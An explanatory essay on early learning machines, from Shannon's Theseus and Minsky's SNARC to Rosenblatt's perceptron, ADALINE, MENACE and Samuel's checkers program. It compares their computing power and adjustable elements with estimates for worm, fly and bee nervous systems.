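# Early learning machines and how much capability a small computing budget can deliver

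## How a computer can be compared with an insect's nervous system

A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, instead of following rules fixed entirely in advance. Researchers built many such machines between 1950 and about 1990, including some that ran mazes and some that recognised shapes. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which ran on an IBM 704, a vacuum-tube computer of the mid-1950s, adjusted how it scored positions. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that the computers in most AI laboratories in those decades were roughly as powerful as an insect's nervous system. Yet a bee, with about a million nerve cells, learns to recognise flowers and find its way home. How much capability can a small amount of computation deliver, and what kept the early machines from delivering more?

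Researchers could have been short of computation, of ideas about how to use it, or of data for their machines to learn from. The binding constraint is the factor that would have raised capability most if it had been increased while the others stayed fixed. This definition is hard to apply because computation and ideas can each be useless without the other. Running a program that cannot learn on a machine a thousand times faster only produces the same moves sooner. A brilliant learning method that needs a thousand trillion steps would have taken an IBM 704 nearly eight hundred years to run. Between these extremes, more of one can often make up for a shortage of the other. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, illustrates this with curves, borrowed from the research group AI Impacts, along which different mixtures of hardware and software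 give the same performance.

Whether slow hardware was the main limit on early learning machines depends partly on how slow it was. Researchers usually judge this by comparing the computer with an insect's nervous system, but the result varies with how the comparison is made.

### Instructions, operations, neurons and weights

An instruction is one basic step of a computer program, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. Engineers rate the speed of general-purpose computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second.

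No fixed rate converts MIPS into FLOP/s. McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* lists both for a few old computers. The IBM 370/158 of 1973 is listed at 0.64 MIPS and 0.23 million FLOP/s, so one FLOP corresponds to about three instructions. On the CDC 6600, a supercomputer of 1964, it corresponds to eleven. MIPS ratings are also hard to compare across machines, because a single instruction does more work on some than on others. The usual reference for 1 MIPS is the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, although it ran only about half a million of its own instructions per second, according to Antonio, a contributor to a mailing list for collectors of old computers. It probably became the reference because it did about as much work as an IBM machine that ran a million.

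A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when its voltage crosses a threshold. The spike travels along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it triggers the release of chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of that push in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse. Computer scientists borrowed the word for artificial learning systems, where a weight is an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit influences another or the output. Learning in these systems consists mostly of changing the weights.

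Training compute is the total number of operations performed while a system learns, whereas the speed needed to run the finished system is measured in operations per second. Training can take far more computation than a single use of the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP it uses to classify one picture. An IBM 704 running without a break for a year would have executed a little over a trillion instructions. Training ResNet-152 would have taken it some eight million years, even if each instruction had done the work of a FLOP.

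### Moravec's conversion from the retina

To say how many MIPS a brain is worth, someone has to find a piece of nervous tissue and a computer program that do the same job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output cable has about a million fibres, and each fibre reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there. The retina handles about ten such images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement in comparable video, so the sum is:

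1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling by volume gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS. Dividing that by 100 billion neurons gives 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. At that rate, a housefly with 100,000 neurons would be equivalent to 100 MIPS, and a bee with a million neurons to 1,000 MIPS.

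Moravec's figure of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what an assembly of about a thousand neurons achieves together. He did not think it was enough to simulate an actual neuron, which can fire a thousand finely timed spikes in that second. The figure also depends on scaling from the retina by volume. The retina has about 100 million neurons, so its 1,000 MIPS work out at 10 instructions per second for each of them. Scaling by neuron count instead would put the human brain at 1 million MIPS and the housefly at 1 MIPS, a hundredth of Moravec's figures.

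Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess it was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for a human brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. That may be right, but nobody had measured the fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate. Carlsmith gives the approach limited weight because the retina may not be representative of the rest of the brain. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells also suggest higher numbers, though Carlsmith considers them even weaker evidence.

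### Counting synapses

The other common method starts from the parts. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asks how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the signals that neurons send one another. There are two main costs. Each time a spike arrives at a synapse, the model must work out its effect on the receiving neuron. In the simplest version that is a single addition (add the weight to the voltage), and Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP to cover complications. Each neuron must also keep deciding whether to fire, for which the allowance is between 100 and a million FLOP/s. The formula is then:

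FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike + neurons × FLOP/s per neuron.

Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, well below what many earlier estimates assumed, mainly because the brain's energy supply could not support much more. The method gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the human brain. Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, falls inside that range, but this is only weak support for it because the range spans a factor of ten thousand.

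Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, applied the method to the honeybee, which has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. With middle values from Carlsmith's ranges (0.3 spikes per second, 10 FLOP per spike, 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron), simulating the synapses requires 3 billion FLOP/s and computing when the neurons fire requires 10 billion, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s in total. The total ranges from 200 million FLOP/s with the lowest values to a little over a trillion with the highest. Shor also had to assume that bee neurons behave like human ones. This is doubtful in at least one respect, because small animals tend to perceive faster changes than large ones, so their neurons may fire more often.

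An estimate of this kind gives an amount of computation that would probably be enough with the right software, not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build one but not whether a cleverer design would need only half. A computer that falls below the estimate for a bee might therefore still do some of what a bee does, and without the right software, even a computer that matches the estimate might do none of it.

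### Old computers beside a worm, a fly and a bee

The animal side of the comparison is much firmer now that neuroscientists can map every connection in a small brain from electron-microscope images. *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) maps the 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses in the brain of a fruit fly larva. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons in an adult fruit fly, with 54.5 million synapses between them; the team's software detected about 130 million synapses in the whole brain. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose wiring biologists published in 1986, has 302 neurons and on the order of 10,000 synapses.

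The table applies both methods to these animals, using the same middle values as for the bee.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses | Moravec's conversion | Synapse counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | about 10,000 | 0.3 MIPS | 3 million FLOP/s |
| Fruit fly larva (brain) | 3,016 | about 548,000 | 3 MIPS | 32 million FLOP/s |
| Adult fruit fly (brain) | 139,255 | 54.5 to 130 million | 139 MIPS | 1.6 to 1.8 billion FLOP/s |
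| Honeybee | about 1 million | about 1 billion | 1,000 MIPS | 13 billion FLOP/s |

Synapse counting gives estimates ten to thirteen times higher than Moravec's in every case, even before allowing for the several instructions that a FLOP could require on an old machine. In brains this small, firing decisions account for most of the total, and the middle value for those is 10,000 operations per neuron, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Errors in the synapse count therefore have little effect. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, a more recent map that includes the fly's nerve cord, has 166,691 neurons and 312 million receiving sites, and those figures would raise the fly's total only to about 2.6 billion FLOP/s.

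Estimates of the IBM 704's speed depend heavily on what is measured. Computer History Wiki's *IBM 704* gives 24 microseconds for an addition and 240 for a multiplication. A program of only additions would therefore run at about 40,000 instructions per second, or 0.04 MIPS, the speed reference works usually quote. McCallum's table gives 0.00635 MIPS, less than a sixth of that, using a figure from Kenneth Knight, who rated hundreds of early computers. According to Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s* (2023), Knight combined about thirty characteristics of each machine, including the time it spent on input and output, and weighted them to resemble real scientific or commercial work. Neither figure supports Moravec's estimate that the 704 had "a good fraction of a MIPS".

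By Moravec's conversion, 0.04 MIPS is equivalent to 40 neurons, and Knight's lower rating is equivalent to six. At 0.04 MIPS, the 704 had about an eighth of the computing power the worm requires. It would have had to be some 3,500 times faster to match the fruit fly and 25,000 times faster to match the bee. The gap is larger when the comparison is based on synapses. According to the specification sheet *IBM 704*, the machine could do at most 12,000 floating-point additions per second, roughly the middle estimate of what a single neuron requires. By that estimate, it was 250 times too slow for the worm and about a million times too slow for the bee.

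Later machines did better, though not steadily. The speeds here are McCallum's, and the last column divides them by Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second.

| Computer | Year | MIPS | Equivalent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 701 | 1953 | 0.00078 | 1 |
| IBM 704 | 1956 | 0.00635 | 6 |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 0.067 | 67 |
| IBM 7094 | 1962 | 0.13 | 130 |
| PDP-10 (KA10 processor) | 1968 | 0.20 | 200 |
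| PDP-10 (KI10 processor) | 1972 | 0.60 | 600 |
| PDP-10 (KL10 processor) | 1975 | 1.47 | 1,470 |
| PDP-11/34 | 1976 | 0.065 | 65 |
| VAX-11/780 | 1979 | 1.00 | 1,000 |

A 1-MIPS machine such as the VAX is the most important case here, because Moravec held that AI programs had to make do with about that much power from 1960 to 1990, and blamed the field's slow progress on it. Moravec described 1 MIPS inconsistently. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, calls it "insect brainpower" in the text and "barely insect power" under a chart, while the caption to a later version of the chart, extended to the year 2000, reads "less than insect power". Moravec's own conversion supports the later wording. At 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, 1 MIPS is equivalent to 1,000 neurons, which is about as many as three worms have, a third of the number in a fruit fly larva, or one per cent of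 the number in a housefly, which Moravec rates at 100 MIPS.

Counting synapses puts the 1-MIPS machine lower still, at about a third of a worm if every instruction did the work of a FLOP. With the lowest value in each of Carlsmith's ranges, the machine exceeds a fly larva, but matching an adult fruit fly would still take nearly twenty times its speed. 1 MIPS equals an adult fly only if each of the fly's neurons takes 10 instructions per second to imitate, the figure for neurons in the human retina. That assumption is not absurd, since much of a fly's brain processes vision. Still, it is generous to call most machines from before 1990 "insect-level hardware", meaning computers whose speed and memory are estimated to equal those of an insect's nervous system.

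### What the comparison leaves out

All of these figures compare totals per second and leave out how the work is done. An insect's neurons operate at the same time, and each synapse stores its own weight where it is used. A computer like the 704 had one processor and a separate memory, and moving each number between them took 12 microseconds. Just reading one weight for each of the fruit fly's 54.5 million traced synapses would have taken it eleven minutes, while a fly has a fraction of a second to avoid a swatter. The computer's advantage is that it can take on any task someone can program, which a nervous system cannot. Moravec reckons that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of one specialised for the job, and puts a human being's ability at general calculation below a millionth of a MIPS.

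Memory is a separate limit, and sometimes a tighter one. Moravec allows one byte for each synapse and observes that computers have tended to have about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS. By that measure, a 1980 machine with 1 MIPS and one megabyte could store the weights of a fruit fly larva nearly twice over, though it would need more memory to record which neuron connects to which. A 704 with 4,096 words of memory (18,432 bytes) could hold a worm's weights and little else. An adult fly's weights would need 54 to 130 megabytes, and a bee's about 1,000.

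An insect also begins life with most of its wiring in place. Moravec describes small nervous systems as apparently "hardwired from birth", and the new wiring diagrams support this for much of the brain. Dorkenwald and colleagues compared their map of a fly's brain with an earlier partial map from another fly and found that cell types and strong connections largely agreed. The main exception was in the mushroom body, which flies need to learn and remember smells. Its principal neurons vary a good deal from one fly to the next. The rest of the wiring evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the bee's 13 billion FLOP/s leaves out that search. A bee may therefore owe some of its sample efficiency, its ability to learn from few examples, to a head start that a machine with untrained weights lacks. Early programmers also gave their machines head starts, in the form of hand-made rules and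 features, which a rating in MIPS does not include either.

Finally, a diagram of synapses omits some signals. Neurons release substances that spread through the surrounding tissue and alter the activity of whole groups of cells, and some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours through electrical junctions. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that such processes would add little to the FLOP/s total even if they matter to behaviour, but stresses that neuroscientists understand very little about how brains process information. The roundworm's wiring diagram was 34 years old when Carlsmith wrote, yet nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. By either method's estimate, inexpensive computers had been fast enough for 302 neurons for decades, so a shortage of MIPS can hardly have been the obstacle.

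## Learning machines made of relays, motors and matchboxes, 1950 to 1963

Several of the first learning machines stored their experience in telephone relays, the positions of knobs, or matchboxes full of coloured beads. They were not computers, so they have no rating in MIPS. Anyone could open one and inspect everything it had learned, which makes it unusually easy to see how little equipment learning can require and how much the builders themselves had to supply.

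### Theseus, a mouse that learned a maze in one run

In 1950 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, built Theseus, a roughly life-size magnetic mouse in a metal maze. The maze had 25 squares, according to MIT Technology Review, and Shannon could rearrange its walls. The mouse's control circuit was under the table top, according to MIT News. It consisted of relays, the electrically operated switches that telephone exchanges used to route calls. The circuit moved a motor-driven magnet, which dragged the mouse through the maze.

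The relays stored the direction in which the mouse had last left each square. Recording one of four directions takes two on-off switches, or two bits, so the maze's 25 squares took 50 bits. On its first run the mouse tried the exits of each square in a fixed rotation, and each time it left a square, the new direction replaced the stored one. If it left a square to the north, met a dead end, came back and left to the east, the relays kept east for that square. Once the mouse had found the goal, it stopped searching and followed the stored directions.

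These directions always lead to the goal. Suppose the mouse left one square for the last time at noon and entered its neighbour. It must have left the neighbour for the last time after noon, and the next square along later still. Each recorded direction therefore takes the mouse to a later point in the first run, so it cannot go in circles and must arrive where that run ended. The route may be longer than necessary, but it contains no dead ends.

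On its second trip Theseus reached the cheese in 12 to 15 seconds without touching a wall, according to Time's *Mouse with a Memory*. If it started in a part of the maze it had not explored, it went back to trial and error until it reached a familiar square.

Theseus needed only one run because it had so little to learn. Shannon had wired in the search procedure, the division of the maze into squares and the overwriting rule, so the machine learned only the 25 directions from experience. After Shannon moved the walls, Theseus had to learn the new layout from scratch. More relays would have allowed a bigger maze, but they would not have made the machine better at learning anything else.

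### SNARC, a machine that learned from reward

Marvin Minsky, then a graduate student, wanted a machine that could learn to run a maze without a built-in procedure for doing so. In the summer of 1951 he and Dean Edmonds, a physics student, built one at Harvard with a couple of thousand dollars from the Office of Naval Research. They called it SNARC, for Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator.

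SNARC had 40 artificial neurons, whose workings Minsky explained in Web of Stories' *Show and tell*, an interview recorded in 2011. Each neuron had a potentiometer, the kind of adjustable resistor found behind a volume knob, and its position set the probability that an incoming signal would get through. A signal that got through charged a capacitor, which served as a short-term memory of the neuron's activity because the charge took a few seconds to drain away. If the operator liked what the machine had done, he pressed a reward button, which started a motor that pulled a chain running past all 40 knobs. A magnetic clutch connected the chain to a knob only if that neuron's capacitor still held charge. The knobs of recently active neurons therefore turned a little, and turned further the more recently the neuron had passed a signal. Their positions served as a long-term memory of what had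 been rewarded.

Minsky and Edmonds wired the neurons together at random on a plugboard. The "rat" was a signal moving through this network, and lights showed its position. SNARC learned a copy of Shannon's maze, but slowly, and Minsky recalled that it could learn some things and not others. He gave no count of runs or errors. With so many valves and soldered joints, something was usually broken, but the random wiring allowed the machine to work anyway.

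Accounts of how many vacuum tubes SNARC used differ by a factor of ten. *The Rat Brain Built from Bomber Parts*, a web article, quotes Minsky as saying 3,000. Minsky told the writer Jeremy Bernstein in 1981 that the machine had 300, and that he and Edmonds had designed each neuron to need only six tubes and a motor. Akst's *Machine, Learning, 1951* and Web of Stories both describe a machine with 40 neurons, about the size of a grand piano. At six tubes per neuron, that makes 240 tubes, much closer to 300 than to 3,000. Accounts of the date also differ. History of Information's *Marvin Minsky's SNARC, Possibly the First Artificial Self-Learning Machine* dates the machine to January 1952, the same date it gives for Minsky's written report.

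SNARC rewarded a neuron that had fired by accident just before the button was pressed as much as one that had steered the rat correctly, and only many repetitions could separate the two. The machine also had no way to consider what would happen if it acted differently. Minsky, the first person to build a neural network, gave up on it soon after the first experiments. As he told Bernstein, he decided that either the idea was bad or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, which he could not afford. With only 40 knobs, SNARC could not show him which was true. He had also thought the digital computers of the day were too small for interesting learning, since they had between a hundred and a thousand memory registers.

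### The Mark I Perceptron

In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, proposed a much larger machine to the Office of Naval Research (Dobson, *Early Machine Learning and Artificial Animal Intelligences*). He used "perceptron" for a whole family of theoretical nerve nets. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", with pattern recognition as a by-product. The Mark I was the version his laboratory built in hardware.

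The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a machine with three layers. The first, the "retina", was a 20 by 20 grid of light sensors in the film plane of a camera. Each of the 400 sensors was either on or off. The second layer had 512 association units. Each could receive up to 15 excitatory and 15 inhibitory wires from the sensors, and it fired when its active excitatory inputs outnumbered the active inhibitory ones by a margin the operator chose. An IBM 704 program picked the connections pseudo-randomly, and people plugged them in by hand. The last layer had eight response units, each of which switched on if the voltages from its association units added up to more than a few thousandths of a volt.

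The machine learned only by changing the output voltages of its association units. Each unit had a potentiometer that set its output between −11 and +11 volts, and a small electric motor turned the potentiometer's shaft. Even at full power, the motor took a minute to turn the shaft a sixteenth of a revolution. Before a new experiment, the operators had to erase the old memory, which meant waiting about ten minutes for the motors to fall silent and then about ten minutes more.

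The training method that Hay and colleagues recommend as generally the best is error correction. The operator shows a picture and looks at the response. If it is right, nothing changes. If it is wrong, the operator closes a switch, and the motors of the association units that fired for this picture turn in whichever direction will reduce the error. As a formula, the perceptron rule is:

new weight = old weight + η × (d − y) × x

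Here x is 1 if the association unit fired and 0 if it did not, y is the machine's response (1 or 0), d is the correct response, and η is the step size, which on the Mark I depended on how long the motors ran.

For example, four association units might have weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a picture might make all but the third fire. The sum is 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.2, below the threshold of zero, so the response is 0. If the correct response is 1 and η is 0.1, the three active weights each rise by 0.1, to 0.3, −0.4 and 0.2, while the third stays at 0.4. The sum is now 0.1 and the response is correct. If it were still wrong, the operator would repeat the step.

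If any setting of the weights classifies all the training pictures correctly, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. Rosenblatt presents a result of this kind as the "principal convergence theorem". The weights can be thought of as an arrow that starts with zero length, and the ideal weights as a second arrow that gets every picture right with some margin. Each correction moves the first arrow at least a fixed distance in the direction of the second, so its reach in that direction grows at least in proportion to the number of corrections. A correction happens only when the first arrow points the wrong way for a picture, so its total length grows no faster than the square root of the number of corrections. An arrow cannot reach further in any direction than its own length, so the corrections must stop.

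The theorem covers only the last layer. The wires from the sensors to the association units stayed as the random program had left them, because nobody had a dependable way to train both layers.

### What the Mark I could recognise, and what newspapers reported

*Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961) gives the Mark I's scores on a series of tests. In each test, the operators trained the machine to respond to a target and then showed it both targets and other shapes. The figures below are for a single look at each picture.

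| Target | Other pictures | Targets detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter X | Nine other letters | 100% | 59% |
| X-shaped cross | Circle, square, triangle, lines, dots | 100% | 17% |
| Circle | Cross, square, triangle, lines, dots | 100% | 29% |
| Ship against clutter | Clutter alone | 83% | 12% |
| Aircraft inside a protective embankment | Embankment alone, aircraft alone, sheds and trenches | 92% | 6% |

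A detection rate of 100 per cent means little on its own, because a machine that always responded would also achieve it. In the letter test, the Mark I responded to every E and every O as if it were an X. Murray reduced false alarms by combining the machine's responses to four positions of the same picture. For the cross, they fell from 27 to 3 per cent in one experiment, with no loss of detection. For the circle, they fell only from 47 to 33 per cent, and detection dropped to 70 per cent. The samples were also small. The 92 per cent for aircraft, for example, was 11 pictures out of 12.

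The ship and aircraft scores depended on a good deal of human preparation, although they look the closest to practical use. An ordinary aerial photograph, reduced to 400 black or white points, became what Murray calls "an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". The experimenters therefore traced the outlines of the objects from photographs, filled them in and projected the solid silhouettes. The tracing had already separated each object from its surroundings, which is much of the work of recognising it. The silhouettes could appear anywhere in the field of view, but always the same way up.

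The press coverage of July 1958 was based on an even simpler task. According to the web page *Mark I Perceptron*, reporters saw a simulation on an IBM 704 that learned to tell left from right in about 50 trials. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* recalls the New York Times headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The newspaper also quoted Rosenblatt as saying that the machine would "grow wiser as it gains experience". Dobson and Mosteirin's *perceptron* (2025), a book of poems assembled partly from the coverage, preserves phrases such as "walk, talk, see, write" and "conscious of their existence". Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster, though he had supplied some of the enthusiasm himself. The hardware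 still confused X with E three years after the coverage.

### ADALINE and the least-mean-squares rule

The perceptron rule uses only the fact that an answer was wrong, but Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, found a way to use the size of the error. Their machine at Stanford University, ADALINE (from "adaptive linear"), was about the size of a lunch pail. The operator entered a pattern on a 4 by 4 array of toggle switches, each of which sent a signal of +1 or −1. ADALINE multiplied each signal by a weight, added the results and a seventeenth weight whose input was always +1, and showed the sum on a meter. The sign of the sum showed which of two classes the machine had assigned to the pattern.

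The 17 weights were potentiometers that the operator turned by hand. After entering a pattern, the operator read the error, meaning the difference between the desired output and the sum on the meter, and changed every weight by one seventeenth of it, in whichever direction reduced the error. In symbols, where s is the signal on a weight's input:

error = desired output − sum of (weight × s)

new weight = old weight + (error ÷ 17) × s

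Suppose a smaller version has four weights, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4, and receives the signals +1 (the constant), +1, −1 and +1. The sum is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the desired output is +1, the error is 0.8, and each weight should change by a quarter of that, or 0.2. The new weights are 0.4, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.2, and the sum is 1. A perceptron would have left the original weights alone, because 0.2 is already on the correct side of zero. ADALINE's operator changed them to move the sum farther from zero, which made it more likely to stay on the correct side when a later pattern contained mistakes.

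Correcting one pattern perfectly usually disturbs the others, but calculus explains why the procedure still works. Plotted against the weights, the average squared error over all patterns forms a bowl, with the best weights at the bottom. For a single pattern, the slope of the squared error with respect to a weight is −2 × error × s. The quickest way downhill is therefore to change each weight in proportion to error × s, and the operator already knows both numbers. A single pattern gives only a rough estimate of the whole bowl's slope, but over many patterns the steps lead towards the bottom. Engineers came to call this the least-mean-squares rule. Its general form replaces the fraction 1/17 with an adjustable step size, and smaller steps make learning slower but steadier.

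In one test, Widrow and Hoff trained ADALINE on six patterns, two versions each of the letters T, G and F, with a different target meter reading for each letter. They report that the machine could usually adapt after ten to twenty patterns and could easily distinguish a dozen basic patterns.

Their more important experiment measured how many examples the machine needed. They made 100 noisy patterns by flipping a tenth of the squares in 3 by 3 versions of X, T, C and J. The best weights they could find, using all 100 patterns, misclassified 12. They then trained ADALINE on ten patterns chosen at random and tested it on the full hundred. Four trials gave 25, 19, 20 and 28 errors. Their theory had predicted that the error rate would exceed the best possible rate by a fraction equal to the number of weights divided by the number of training patterns. With ten weights and ten patterns, the predicted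 excess was 100 per cent, or 24 errors in total, and the average was 23. This led to the practical advice to use about five examples for every input, which keeps the excess near 20 per cent. The result is an early quantitative account of sample efficiency, in which the limit is the amount of data, and faster arithmetic would not have reduced the number of examples the machine needed.

ADALINE also had a limit that more data could not remove. A weighted sum can separate two classes only if a single flat boundary divides them, so it cannot, for instance, pick out the patterns in which exactly one of two switches is up. Widrow and Hoff knew that the functions it can compute become a vanishingly small fraction of all possible ones as inputs increase. They expected networks of ADALINEs to overcome this and to be no harder to train than a single one, which was far too optimistic.

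### MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes

Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, built a machine in the early 1960s that had no electrical parts at all. MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, played the opening side in noughts and crosses. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, describes 287 matchboxes, one for each essentially different position in which the opening player might have to move. Rotations and reflections of the same position shared a box. (Chalkdust's *Menace* gives 304 boxes.)

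Each box held beads whose colours stood for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it, and the first bead to reach the front determined where MENACE played. The first box started with four beads for each move, the boxes for MENACE's second turn with three, those for its third with two and those for its fourth with one. After a win, the operator added three beads to each box used in the game, matching the colour drawn from that box. After a draw, the operator added one. After a loss, the operator removed the beads that had been drawn.

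Suppose MENACE opens in the centre and the opponent puts a cross in the middle of the top row. MENACE takes the top left corner, which threatens a diagonal, and the opponent blocks at the bottom right. MENACE then takes the bottom left corner. It now threatens both the left column and the other diagonal, and the opponent can block only one. The opponent takes the top right corner and MENACE completes the left column. The boxes change as follows.

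| MENACE's move | Beads for this move before | Chance | Beads for this move after the win | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 of 12 | 33% | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| Top left | 3 of 12 | 25% | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| Bottom left | 2 of 10 | 20% | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| Middle left | 1 of 3 | 33% | 4 of 6 | 67% |

An untrained MENACE would play this whole sequence against the same replies in about one game in 180, rising to about one in 21 after a single win.

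If the last bead had instead made MENACE play the middle of the bottom row, the opponent would have won by completing the right-hand column. That box contained only one bead for the move, so removing it would have prevented MENACE from ever repeating the mistake. The chance of opening in the centre would have fallen only from 33 to 27 per cent. Michie intended this difference, reasoning that later moves usually contribute more to the result. SNARC's draining capacitors similarly favoured recent actions.

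The clearest figure for the speed of learning comes from a version that Michie ran on a Pegasus 2 computer at about one game a second. When both sides learned by playing each other, they reached near-expert play within minutes, after a few hundred games. This version multiplied the odds of a move, where the matchboxes added beads. Michie warned against comparing its speed with that of MENACE in its first tournament against a human, because a learner meets only a small part of the game against a skilled or predictable opponent but every part of it against a random one. Two trial runs against random play never became infallible, almost certainly because the rewards were too strong and the program settled on bad moves too early. Michie's remedy was to judge each result against the recent average, so that a draw counted as a success for a player that usually lost and as a failure for one that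 usually won. This improved the choice of what to reward and added almost no computation.

### How these machines compare with an insect

An insect's synapses are the nearest equivalent to the machines' knobs, motors and beads. The table divides the number of synapses in a fruit fly larva's brain, about 548,000, by the number of adjustable elements in each machine. MENACE's total is an estimate because most of its boxes started with three to five colours of bead.

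| Machine | What experience changed | Adjustable elements | Larval synapses per element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theseus | Direction stored for each square | 25 | 22,000 |
| SNARC | Knob positions | 40 | 14,000 |
| Mark I Perceptron | Motor-driven voltages | 512 | 1,100 |
| ADALINE | Hand-turned knobs | 17 | 32,000 |
| MENACE | Number of beads of each colour | about 1,000 | 550 |

The figures in the last column would be about a hundred times higher for an adult fruit fly. They overstate the gap in learning capacity because much of a fly's wiring is probably inborn. The Mark I also had fixed wiring. If every association unit used all 30 of its possible inputs, the machine had 15,360 fixed connections and 512 adjustable ones. That total of 15,872 is more than a roundworm has and about a thirty-fifth of what the larva has.

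These machines needed little calculation, even by the standards of 1960. Twenty patterns on ADALINE required 340 turns of a knob, and Widrow and Hoff note that the routine "requires no thought on the part of the operator". Three hundred games on MENACE would require at most 1,200 changes to the contents of a box. Learning on this scale takes almost no computation, provided that people have first made the task tiny and chosen the machine's inputs. Michie had drawn every position on the front of a box and worked out which ones were equivalent, so MENACE did not have to recognise that two boards were alike. He wrote that such a device is adequate only if the choices it can face are few enough to list individually. Checkers has too many positions to give each one a matchbox, so a program that learns checkers has to judge positions it has never seen.

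## Arthur Samuel's checkers program, 1952 to 1967

Arthur Samuel of IBM had a checkers program running on the IBM 701 in 1952 and rewrote it for the IBM 704 in 1954. By 1955 he had a version that could learn, which he demonstrated on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. A computer that considered three billion of them per second would take 10²¹ centuries. The program therefore had to estimate how good a position was without playing the game to the end, and Samuel wanted its estimates to improve with experience.

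### Looking ahead and scoring positions

Before each move, the program worked out the positions that could arise over the next few turns and scored them. The score was a weighted sum, which Samuel called a polynomial:

score = piece advantage + (weight 1 × term 1) + (weight 2 × term 2) + …

Each term compared the two sides on one property, such as how many squares they could move to. Piece advantage counted a king as one and a half ordinary pieces, and the program could not change the weight of this term.

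The program assumed that its opponent would always choose the move that led to the lowest score for the program. Suppose the program has two possible moves (the numbers are invented). After move A, the opponent can reach positions worth +1 or +3 to the program. After move B, the opponent can reach positions worth −2 or +5. The opponent will choose the lower number each time, so A is worth +1 and B only −2. The program plays A, even though B could lead to the highest score, and gives its present position a score of +1. Passing scores back up the tree of moves in this way is called minimaxing.

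The program normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. It searched further wherever a capture was pending, because a piece count is unreliable halfway through an exchange, but it stopped at 20 moves because it had no memory left to record the sequence. A turn took about 30 seconds. By Samuel's timings, making one move on the internal board took 1.5 milliseconds and scoring the result with 16 terms took 7.5 milliseconds, so the program could score at most about 3,300 positions per turn.

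### Learning by storing positions

Samuel's simpler learning method, which he called rote learning, saved each position that came up in play, together with the score that looking ahead had given it. If a later search reached that position three moves ahead, the program could use the saved score, which already accounted for three further moves. The search then effectively looked six moves ahead with almost no extra computation. The program saved the improved score too, so a search in a third game could effectively look nine moves ahead.

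Early attempts failed because the program scored near and distant wins the same. With two kings against one, almost every position is a win, so every move led to a stored win and the program kept moving without making progress. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly each time the program passed it back one move, so that nearer wins scored higher.

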